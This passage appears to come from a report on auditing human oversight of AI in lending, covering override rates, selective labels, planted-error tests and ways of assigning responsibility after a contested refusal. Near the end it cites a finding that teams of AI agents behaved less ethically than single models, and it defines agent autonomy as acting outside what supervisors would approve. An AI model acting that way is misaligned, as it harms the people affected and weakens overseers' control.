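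| H-G5: operator enablement | Overseers lack information about the system and its limits | Officers do not know the model's error rate |

These categories do not follow the law exactly. For example, L-G2 treats an operator's identity as a mandatory field, but Article 12 does not require it for credit scoring. The 80 unrecorded overrides fit L-G1 only if the lender counts overrides among the events it must log. They do not fit H-G3, because the officers could override the model.

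Driouich and colleagues also built software that assigns these categories from an organisation's answers to a compliance questionnaire. On 41 answers about nine AI systems, it had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.53 for the best alternative they tested. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed gaps and false alarms. The test was small and included only two of the five logging categories, L-G2 and L-G3.

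A questionnaire also cannot reveal a gap that the organisation does not know about. In August 2025, anyone answering from Microsoft's documentation would have written that Copilot Studio logged the publication of agents. The ten categories are therefore more useful for organising repairs than for finding missing records, and none of them covers an entry that is complete but false.

### Sampling for defects that matching cannot find

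*Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether an action appears in a log from whether its entry has enough detail to reconstruct what happened. Matching tests only whether the action appears, so it can miss a defect like the one in Copilot's log of file reads, where the entry existed but did not name the file. It also cannot detect when an officer has recorded a wrong reason. To check that, the auditor has to read the case documents and see whether they support what the officer wrote.

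Nobody has time to do this for 9,910 matched records, so the auditor takes a random sample. Suppose a share p of all the records is defective. The chance that one randomly chosen record is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that all n records in a sample are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

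When p is small, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this shortcut to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients.

If the auditor finds one defect, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one as well as the chance of none. For 300 records, the bound is the value of p that solves:

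(1 − p)³⁰⁰ + 300p(1 − p)²⁹⁹ = 0.05

| Records sampled | Defects found | 95% upper bound on the defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | About 5% |
| 300 | 0 | About 1% |
| 300 | 1 | About 1.6% |

McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces a table from the American accountants' guide to sampling, gives the same bounds for 300 records. If a sample of 300 has no defects, up to about 99 of the 9,910 records could still be defective. With one defect in the sample, that limit rises to nearly 160.

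These bounds assume random sampling, with every record equally likely to be chosen. They do not hold if a manager picks the files or the auditor takes the first 300 of the month. They also do not cover the 90 decisions with no AI record, which could not enter the sample. If a selected file is missing, replacing it with another would bias the result. The PCAOB suggests first checking whether treating the missing item as defective would change the conclusion. If it would, the auditor needs other evidence.

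The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises any defect in the files they review. A false reason can fit the documents, so the bound covers only the kinds of defect that the review can detect. Having a second person independently review some of the same files would give the lender some idea of how many defects the auditor misses.

A sample of all records may also provide little information about a small group within it. Only about 13 of the 300 would be logged overrides, and even if all 13 were clean, the upper bound for overrides would be about 21%. The auditor should draw a separate random sample of 59 from the 420 logged overrides, which would lower that bound to about 5% if all 59 were clean.

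## Judging whether overrides and approvals are sound

By reconciling the AI log with the loan ledger, the lender found 500 overrides, including 80 that nobody had logged. It now knows how often officers disagreed with the model, but it still has to find out whether those overrides were sound and whether officers were right to agree with the model in the other 9,410 matched cases.

### What an override rate means

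Loan officers overrode about 5% of recommendations. That rate could come from careful officers using a good model, or from officers who accept almost every recommendation without thinking. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. Neither rate shows whether anyone thought about the individual cases.

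High override rates are just as hard to interpret. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. The paper argues that overrides are valuable information because a clinician who knew the patient chose a different action, whereas most people take such figures as proof that the alerts are poor or that staff are tired of them. The paper's argument holds only for clinicians who considered the alert before dismissing it.

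People may also follow a recommendation without believing it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because judges can more easily defend a decision that followed a recommendation if things go wrong.

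### Selective labels

The natural way to judge an override is by its outcome, but the lender can do this only where it made the loan. It can see whether borrowers repaid in the 300 cases where officers turned a refusal into an approval, but nobody can observe whether applicants would have repaid in the 200 cases where officers turned an approval into a refusal.

The problem of selective labels arises when a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome needed to judge it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains how this skews what a model learns. A model trained on past loans learns to predict default only among applicants whom an officer already thought safe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that testing credit models on approved applicants misrepresents the models' accuracy and fairness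 for all applicants.

Selective labels can also make people's decisions look better than they are. A loan officer who refuses every doubtful applicant will have very few defaults, no matter how many sound borrowers they turn away.

One way around the problem is to compare officers who differ in leniency. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each of two officers. The lenient officer approves 900, of which 63 default. The strict officer approves 700, of which 35 default. Since random assignment makes the two groups similar, the 200 extra approvals probably account for the 28 extra defaults. This gives an estimated default rate of 14% among people the strict officer would have refused. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes similar comparisons of bail and immigration detention decisions.

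The arithmetic assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict officer would. If they disagree about who is risky, the 14% could be badly wrong. Random assignment is also essential, because a senior officer who gets the difficult cases will have more defaults than a colleague of equal skill.

Another method uses cases near the approval threshold. Applicants who score one point above it are much like those who score one point below, so repayment of loans just above the threshold indicates how people just below would repay. The method reveals little about applicants far from the threshold. It also fails if officers rerun the model with altered inputs until an applicant passes, as some did at the bank Berg and colleagues studied, because the group just above the threshold then includes applicants whose scores were manipulated.

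The 2018 paper proposes using agreement among experts. If officers consistently refuse a certain kind of applicant, the analyst assumes that those applicants would have defaulted. This may be reasonable when the officers are very reliable, but if they all share a prejudice, the analyst will count applicants refused out of prejudice as people who would have defaulted.

An analyst who does not want to rely on these assumptions can calculate a range by supposing first that every refused applicant would have repaid, and then that every one would have defaulted, but the range is often too wide to be useful. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that exact estimates are possible if the records contain everything relevant that influenced the decision and every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. Recording what officers saw makes the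 first condition more plausible.

The lender could also approve a small random share of the applicants its officers want to refuse. This gives the most direct evidence, but some of those people would take on debts they could not repay, so the lender should limit the trial to small loans near the cut-off.

### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used differences between judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city to test whether overrides improved bail decisions. A risk tool scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. The law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial.

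Their 2023 working paper, which has the same headline results as the published article, covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 18% of recommendations overall, but they overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026), which is about caseworkers, recommends calculating a separate override rate for each direction, using only the cases where an override in that direction was possible.

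The court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, which made the following comparison possible:

1. The researchers calculated the share of defendants each judge released, and the share of those who then missed court or were arrested again.
2. They plotted these two figures for all the judges and extended the trend to a judge who released everyone. This gave an estimate of how all defendants would behave if released. They repeated it for defendants below various risk scores.
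3. They compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated the misconduct rate had the tool picked the 80% with the lowest scores.

Holding the release rate fixed makes the result depend only on whom the judge chooses to release, which avoids penalising a judge for being stricter or more lenient than the tool.

About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% of all judges did worse than random selection (standard error 14 percentage points). On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points.

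Judges' override rates had no statistically significant relationship with their skill, and better and worse judges overrode the tool for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups differed in how they used information the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

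These results depend on extending the trend correctly, though the researchers got similar answers when they extended it in several other ways. Without using the random assignment, they could say only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the tool. Their estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify who was good, so a lender with fewer cases should be very cautious about ranking its officers this way.

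### Child-welfare workers who saw faulty scores

An older study gives a more favourable picture of human judgement. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gave each referral a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

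The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some inputs, often by returning zero for information that existed. As a result, some families received the wrong score. Most errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

The researchers had both the score that staff saw and a score recalculated later from corrected data. If the county had overwritten the faulty scores with the corrected ones, the researchers could not have recreated the originals, because nobody could reproduce the fault. A worker who had sensibly overridden a score that was too low would then have appeared in the study to be following a high one.

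Across 11,802 referrals, staff departed more often from scores that were wrong:

- They chose to investigate 66% of all the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label.
- Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others.
- When they investigated cases in that second group, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

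The last result matters because the corrected score is only a prediction. The result suggests that staff had found families who needed help, though it covers only the cases they investigated. Staff were worse at noticing when scores were too high, except among the very highest scores.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why staff did well, but they suggest two likely reasons. Staff still had the original call and the county's records, so they could see family history that the software had missed. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and a worker trained only with the tool might not have noticed what it missed.

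### What the two studies imply for a lender

| | Bail judges | Child-welfare workers |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers tested | Whether overrides improved on the tool across ordinary cases | Whether people departed from scores that were wrong |
| Standard of comparison | Missed court dates and new arrests | Score recalculated from corrected data |
| What people knew beyond the score | Mostly a written report; they usually decided before the hearing | The call itself and the county's records |
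| Main result | 90% did worse than the tool | They departed from wrong scores more often than from right ones |

The results are compatible because someone can notice that a family with a long history has an oddly low score and still be worse than a sound model at predicting ordinary cases. Loan officers are therefore more likely to help by catching an outdated payslip than by guessing which of two similar applicants will repay. They can catch the payslip only if they have the documents and time to read them.

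Recent work in lending supports this. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese small-business lender that randomly assigns each application to a loan officer. The officer sees the AI's recommendation, meets the applicant online for about half an hour and decides. On average, loans earned more on the officers' terms than the researchers estimated they would have earned on the AI's. The gain was larger when the officer's notes contained information the AI lacked, such as an explanation for a lawsuit, and smaller when the officer and applicant came from the same town. But the study covers only approved loans, so it does not show how many good borrowers the officers refused.

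In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes a field experiment he ran on loan evaluators. Showing evaluators the main reasons behind the model's recommendation barely changed how often they disagreed with it, but made their overrides more accurate. They were better at noticing when the model's reasons contradicted each other. A manager watching only the override rate would have missed the improvement. Lu also found that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

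Doctors can improve on poor advice too. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 American critical care physicians considered difficult cases with advice from an AI system that performed badly on them. Those who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. They would have chosen it 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice.

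A lender cannot prove its officers' expertise from its logs alone. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) analysed the records of college advisers who used an algorithm to identify struggling students. They estimate that about two in three interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm did not have, and the advisers' notes supported this. They also prove that observational data cannot show that the advisers' choices were expert, so showing it requires an experiment.

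### Defaults among the loan desk's overrides

A year later, the lender can check how many of the 300 loans that officers approved against the model's advice have defaulted. It compares their default rate with the 9% rate for loans that scored just above the cut-off, which are the riskiest loans it normally makes.

| Loans | Number | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by override, logged | 250 | 22 | 8.8% |
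| Approved by override, unlogged | 50 | 14 | 28% |
| All approved by override | 300 | 36 | 12% |
| Benchmark | | | 9% |

At the benchmark rate, 27 of the 300 loans would have defaulted, so there were nine more than expected. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor calculates the standard error, the typical size of random variation in a rate:

√(0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.0165, or 1.65 percentage points

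The 3-point excess is about 1.8 standard errors. If the true rate were 9%, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time. The result is only suggestive, and it would be weaker still if the auditor allowed for uncertainty in the benchmark.

An auditor who checked only the logged overrides would have found a default rate slightly below the benchmark and concluded that nothing was wrong. The 50 loans approved through unlogged overrides, however, had 14 defaults. If their true default rate were 9%, the lender would expect four or five, and the chance of 14 or more would be roughly 1 in 10,000. With only 50 loans, the true rate is still uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 42%.

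This does not show why the unlogged loans went badly. Officers may have been doing favours, or the form may have failed on a busy afternoon. The auditor should read all 50 files to find out.

The benchmark also tests only whether these loans were as safe as others the lender accepts. Suppose 20% of all applicants below the cut-off would default, but only 12% of those the officers approved did. The officers would have shown skill in picking safer applicants, even though the loans were riskier than the lender wanted.

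The 200 refusals, 170 logged and 30 unlogged, have no default rate because no loans were made. The refused applicant is one of the 30. If the lender assigns cases to officers at random, it could estimate how such people would have repaid by comparing strict and lenient officers. It could also ask a second officer to decide a sample of these applications without seeing the first decision. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the outcome depends on which officer an applicant gets, though it would not show which officer was right.

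A pattern of overrides can be unfair even when borrowers repay well. The EDPS reports an experiment on 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow a fair AI system than an unfair one and tended to put their employer's interests first. The lender should therefore also compare how often officers override the model for applicants of different groups who have similar files.

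### Testing acceptances with planted errors

Loan defaults are weak evidence of how carefully officers review the recommendations they accept, because a sound model will be right even if nobody checks it. The lender can test their care by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many the officers catch. Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, software that adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage and tells screeners straight away whether they spotted them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies report how many planted flaws get past their reviewers.

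A test at the loan desk needs some safeguards:

- Officers and their representatives agree to the test beforehand. They know that test cases will appear over the next few months, but not which ones.
- The auditor uses invented applicants, so no real person waits longer or gets the wrong answer.
- The software stops each test case before it can produce a payment, a letter or a credit check. The auditor keeps a list of test cases elsewhere, so they don't distort the lender's other figures.
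- The lender uses the results to improve training and the screen, and does not discipline officers for missing an error.
- Officers learn the result soon afterwards, while they can still remember the case.

The errors an auditor plants in test cases should resemble real ones, such as an old payslip or a document belonging to someone else. The auditor also needs test cases without errors, since an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

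Suppose officers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, or 40%. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate, where p is the share caught, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If officers catch the errors in 20 of 50 test cases, their true catch rate is probably between about 28% and 54%. If 100 real applications a month contained similar errors, officers would probably miss between 46 and 72 of them. The test is too small to compare individuals. If ten officers had five test cases each, one might catch three errors and another only one by luck.

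Forty per cent is close to what *EduPanel* (2026) found when experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct ratings. Even when they noticed a problem, they often left their own rating unchanged. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. The loan desk should therefore record both whether an officer noticed the error and whether they acted on it.

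Officers who know a test is under way may read more carefully than usual, which would inflate the catch rate. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Comparing catch rates on the same test before and after a change is more reliable, for example to see whether officers catch more old payslips once the screen displays the date.

### What review times can show

A very short review time can rule out a careful check, because a reviewer can't read a 30-page bank statement in 20 seconds, but a long review time does not prove that anyone read the document.

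*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how the amount of checking affects how many planted errors an AI reviewer finds in financial figures. The reviewer caught none without looking anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. These results may not carry over to human reviewers.

Checking everything is not always worthwhile, however. The researchers told the model that each lookup took three minutes and each missed error wasted ten hours. A full check of nine lookups therefore took 27 minutes, and it saved time overall only if more than 4.5% of drafts (27 ÷ 600) contained an error. By the same reasoning, an officer who quickly accepts a simple application may be using their time well.

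The lender can find out whether quick decisions are a problem among its own officers by comparing decision times with the results of the planted-error test. If officers miss far more errors when they decide in under a minute, it has grounds to slow them down. It should also look at when they decide, because Chen and colleagues found that officers added less value at peak hours and around national holidays. This suggests that the remedy may be a smaller workload.

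### How targets distort overrides

Managers who track an override rate may want to set a target for it. Bank regulators have long worried about high rates. In 1997 the OCC, which supervises national banks in the United States, listed "excessive overrides" among the misuses of credit scoring. BankersOnline, a trade site, repeats a rumour that examiners look for discrimination when overrides exceed 10%, but says that no written procedure contains this limit. A lender that set its officers a 10% limit would therefore have no known basis for it.

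Pressure can change the override rate without improving decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual behavior soon after the election. In Poland, according to the EDPS, some managers at public employment offices discouraged or banned overrides of a system that sorted job seekers because they feared scrutiny from above, so a low override rate there partly reflected that fear.

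Output targets can be just as harmful. The EDPS describes how staff on Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, issued debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied an experiment in which a bank paid some loan officers according to the volume of loans they made. The number of new loans rose by 31% and the default rate by 24%, although the approved loans looked no different in the bank's data. The officers had apparently overlooked warning signs that the data did not capture.

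Rewarding good outcomes works better but has side effects. In July 2024, the lender that Chen and colleagues studied began counting the quality of approved loans in its officers' evaluations. Personal ties and pressure to approve loans then did less damage, and officers' extra information became more valuable, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more harm. Officers judged on defaults could also reject more applicants.

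A target for the override rate would also make the loan desk's records less accurate. Officers logged 420 overrides, or 4.2% of the matched recommendations. If managers set a limit of 4%, officers could meet it by leaving another 24 overrides off the form, without changing any decisions. The lender should instead treat a sudden rise or fall in the rate as a reason to read files.

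## Reconstructing a contested decision and assigning responsibility

The lender can use override rates and planted errors to judge its officers as a group, but the refused applicant has complained about one decision. An investigator has to work out what happened and in what order, then which events made the difference between approval and refusal, and only then whether anyone is to blame. Treating these as one question leads to mistakes. The committee's instruction came before the refusal, but that does not prove it caused the refusal. Even if it did, the committee may have acted reasonably.

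### Investigating with the broken records

The investigator has a recommendation to approve, a refusal in the loan ledger, and signed minutes containing the committee's instruction.

1. To fix the timeline, the investigator puts these in order: instruction, recommendation, refusal. The agent left no entry, so the application's own history begins with a file that already contains an income figure.
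2. To recover what the agent and the officer saw, the investigator can only ask the officer, who has handled many applications since.
3. The policy in force was to be stricter on borderline cases. Nobody defined "borderline" or cited any evidence, so the investigator cannot tell whether the policy covered this applicant.
4. To find what would have changed the outcome, the investigator could rerun the model, but it recommended approval anyway. Nobody suspects the payslip, so nobody tests it.

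The investigator will probably report that an officer overrode the model without giving a reason, and recommend retraining the officer. The report would be accurate, but the agent would go on supplying old payslips.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases like this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they only partly controlled, which protects the system. The officer is easy to blame because nobody else's name is in the applicant's file.

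### Investigating with complete records

If the lender had kept the gateway's entry and the officer's form, and had properly recorded the committee's policy as a temporary waiver, the investigator could build a much fuller timeline of the same events.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months before the application | Employer issues the payslip | Document store |
| 9 days before | Committee tells officers to refuse borderline applications if the repayment is over half of monthly income, after checking the payslip's date | Committee's waiver |
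| 10:02:11 | Agent requests an income document | Gateway |
| 10:02:12 | Store returns the old payslip | Document store |
| 10:03 | Model recommends approval, three points above the threshold | Model log |
| 14:20 | Officer opens the case | Officer's form |
| 14:22 | Officer refuses, without opening the payslip, because income is too low | Officer's form |

The investigator should check that the clocks agree before relying on this order. If the document store's clock were two seconds slow, the payslip would appear to arrive before the agent requested it.

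The store's log also shows that the payslip came from an earlier application and that the applicant had not sent a newer one. The agent's checklist required only "an income document", so the old payslip satisfied it and nobody requested another. The officer saw the income figure without its date. The waiver covered scores within five points of the threshold, so it applied.

The applicant's complaint includes a payslip from the month of the application. The repayment is 53% of the income shown on the old payslip but 41% of the income on the new one. The investigator can now change one factor at a time.

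| Change | Likely outcome | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent supplies a current payslip | Approval, because the repayment is below half of income | Strong: the investigator can rerun the model and apply the rule, but has to infer the officer's decision |
| Officer checks the payslip's date | Officer asks for a newer payslip, then approves | Fairly strong: the waiver required this check |
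| Committee never issues the waiver | Officer probably accepts the recommendation | Weaker: it depends on how this officer treated similar cases before the waiver |
| Officer never sees the recommendation | Refusal | Fairly strong: the officer's reason was the income figure |

The old payslip, the missed check and the waiver were each necessary for the refusal, so it has no single cause. The recommendation came before the refusal but did not cause it.

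### What remains in dispute

The officer broke a written duty to check the date, but could say in their defense that the screen hid it and that managers expected a decision every two minutes. The investigator would need a record of that afternoon's queue to judge the claim about managers' expectations.

The committee acted without a study, but it admitted this and set an expiry date. However, its record includes the complaints manager's objection that the rule was only as reliable as the income figure. The committee therefore knew about the risk and relied on officers to catch it, without checking whether their screen showed the figure's date. Whoever wrote the agent's checklist broke no written rule, though a careful person might have asked for a recent payslip.

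The officer's stated reason might also be false. Comparing the officer's other decisions could strengthen or weaken that suspicion without settling it.

Even when the records are complete, the officer can still end up in the "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the wider system's failure. "Payslip not opened" is the most damning entry in the file, and a reader may stop there. An investigator can guard against this by listing every event that changed the outcome before discussing anyone's fault.

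The lender doesn't have to settle these disputes before it acts. It can reconsider the application with the new payslip, change the checklist and search for other applicants with the same problem.

### How Audita attributes harm among several agents

Changing one thing at a time fails when two events were each enough to cause the harm. Suppose the applicant's file also wrongly listed a missed card payment, and another rule required refusal for that. Correcting either error alone would still leave a refusal, so the test would clear both. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a method that handles such cases, designed mainly for groups of AI agents and robots:

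1. Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. The system seals the messages in a tamper-evident log.
2. The operator defines the harm as a condition that is either true or false.
3. Audita discards any command whose effect never reached the harm.
4. It searches for the smallest sets of events that would have prevented the harm had they gone differently. A required action that nobody took counts as an event.
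5. It reruns the incident with each proposed cause changed, and reports the cause only if the harm becomes less likely.
6. It compares each party's conduct with that party's declared duties, and reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately.

The score for a set of causes is:

responsibility = 1 ÷ (events changed + events held fixed)

Some tests hold other events fixed as they happened, and the formula counts those events too. Each party receives the highest score of any set it belongs to. In the example with two errors, both have to change to alter the outcome, so each scores 1/2. In the applicant's actual case, changing any one of the three causes would have altered the outcome, so each scores 1. The scores add up to 3 because they measure involvement, not shares of blame.

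Du and Chen first tested Audita on language models that worked together on school mathematics problems, with some planted faults. They measured error as the distance between the reported responsibility scores and the correct ones. Audita had an error of 0.159, even without access to the correct answers to the problems, compared with 0.223 for the best existing alternative and 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. The comparison favours Audita, however, because Du and Chen defined the correct scores with the same account of duty and causation that it uses. When they removed the duties from Audita, its error rose to 0.408.

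Another test of Audita used simulated accidents in a robot facility, with structures drawn partly from 42 public accident records. Audita assigned responsibility correctly in every type of accident planted in the simulation. On 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it assigned responsibility to nobody, whereas the language-model judges always assigned it to someone, even when the prompt offered "none" as an answer. An organisation that uses a chatbot to assign responsibility from its logs therefore risks blaming someone for an accident that was nobody's fault.

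Audita depends on three assumptions:

- Investigators can rerun the system exactly. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version identified the responsible agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for the language-model judges.
- All influence between the parties passes through the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination elsewhere, Audita missed some responsibility, although it did not blame anyone wrongly.
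- Nobody steals a signing key.

The loan desk could meet the third assumption but not the first two, because nobody can rerun an officer's decision and a manager can pressure an officer in a corridor conversation. Audita would be more useful for the steps that software handles, for example to trace how the payslip reached the model.

Even where the assumptions hold, people still have to specify the duties. When Du and Chen kept the causes the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. At the loan desk, whoever wrote the checklist is at fault under a rule that requires recent documents, but not otherwise.

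### Whether a harm can have no responsible person

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does, contrary to the assumption made so far in the investigation. People are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act on them. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that specifies its behaviour. An operator who uses the machine as specified accepts responsibility for the results, while the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the specification.

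A machine that keeps learning in use disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which loses the company money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot bridge.

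The refused applicant's case does not fit this argument well. The lender's model stays fixed between versions, and anyone who had thought about the checklist could have predicted that an old payslip would satisfy it. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without an adequate warning. The same reasoning could apply to a lender that deploys an agent it knows to be unpredictable. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023), which discusses attitudes such as anger and resentment, argues against the broader worry that AI systems undermine the ways people hold one another responsible.

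In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias identified only one of four gaps. The last column of the table applies their distinctions to record-keeping.

| Gap | What goes wrong | What records can do |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody is blameworthy, because nobody intended, foresaw or controlled the harm | Show who knew what, which may confirm that nobody is to blame |
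| Moral accountability | People cannot explain their reasons to one another, like a doctor who cannot explain an AI-assisted diagnosis | Preserve reasons that people had, but not create reasons they lacked |
| Public accountability | Citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private supplier did the work | Help a great deal, if the public body can obtain the supplier's records |
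| Active responsibility | People who design or use AI are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it | Help little, unless someone reads them and acts |

Du and Chen intend Audita to address the culpability and public accountability gaps. Even a perfect log or causal analysis would not make an engineer care whether the payslip was recent.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that bureaucracies created such gaps long before machine learning. They criticise "technical solutionism", the belief that better AI techniques alone can solve the problem. They would presumably object to a lender that bought an audit system and changed nothing else. They propose designing the whole system of people and technology to respond to human reasons and suit people's abilities. In the loan case, that would include showing the payslip's date to the officer who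 has to check it.

### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, turn the idea of a responsibility gap into a theorem about groups of people and AI agents. They set four requirements for dividing responsibility among individuals:

- Only those who causally contributed to an outcome can bear responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
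- At least one member bears more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 1.

The theorem covers groups in which at least one person and one AI agent influence each other in a feedback loop. Each agent's autonomy is a score from 0 to 1, calculated by multiplying how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. A is the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop, and C is the number of members in the smallest loop.

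Some outcomes depend only on the members of that loop, so nobody outside it can bear responsibility for them. Each member can foresee such an outcome with probability at most 1 − A, which limits the total responsibility to C(1 − A). The shares have to add up to 1, so the requirements conflict when:

C(1 − A) < 1, or A > 1 − 1/C

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If A is 0.7, the shares can add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. An audit trail doesn't help unless it reduces the agents' autonomy, for example by letting supervisors learn what the agents believe.

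The proof also assumes that each agent's behaviour is roughly a mixture of following people and acting independently, that the loop settles into one stable state, and that members can foresee an outcome only if they influence it.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's own examples do not meet the conditions. A hospital system has an autonomy of 0.175 and a trading system 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.67, and a government office has no feedback loop. Only a more autonomous version of the trading system exceeds the threshold. They chose these figures themselves and did not measure any working institution. Their tests on 3,000 computer-generated groups check the mathematics but not whether such groups exist. The loan desk has no feedback loop within a single application, because work passes from the agent to the model to the officer. A loop could form over months if the lender retrained the model on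 its officers' decisions.

The requirements are also open to question. A driver who speeds past a school may foresee only a small chance of hitting a child, but few people would limit the driver's blame to that percentage. Institutions also don't always divide responsibility into shares that add up to 1. Under joint and several liability, a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole harm when it can't be divided among them. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine as a precedent for sharing responsibility above their threshold, and accept that the conflict disappears if a group as a whole can be responsible. The theorem therefore shows a problem with one way of dividing responsibility among individuals.

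### Assigning responsibility in advance

Before anything goes wrong, an institution can also decide who will answer for a system. The lender could make the head of loan operations answerable for the agent's documents and the committee's chair answerable for its policy. Both would then have accepted a duty to explain what happened and put it right, and to face consequences if they did not, whether or not they had foreseen this refusal.

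This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can be held to account, but it does not show that anyone deserves blame. Matthias would object that accepting responsibility is fair only if the person also has control. Tibebu and Shemtaga similarly note that naming a single overseer assigns all the responsibility, but fails their first two requirements if the overseer had no influence on the outcome. Such an overseer would be a moral crumple zone that the lender created on purpose. To avoid this, the lender has to give the named person the power to stop the agent, access to its records and enough time to use both.

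Assigning responsibility is harder when several companies are involved. Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues on a law journal's blog that emerging liability rules assume a single agent, while companies already build systems in which one agent delegates tasks to others from different suppliers. Until the law covers such systems, the lender's contract with each supplier should state who is responsible for each step.

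### Naming a safety lead in a team of AI agents

Some experimental evidence on naming a responsible party comes from teams consisting only of AI agents. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found across 12 tasks that teams of models behaved less ethically than single models (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, 2026). Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues investigated why (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026), using five Claude models from Anthropic, where two of the researchers work.

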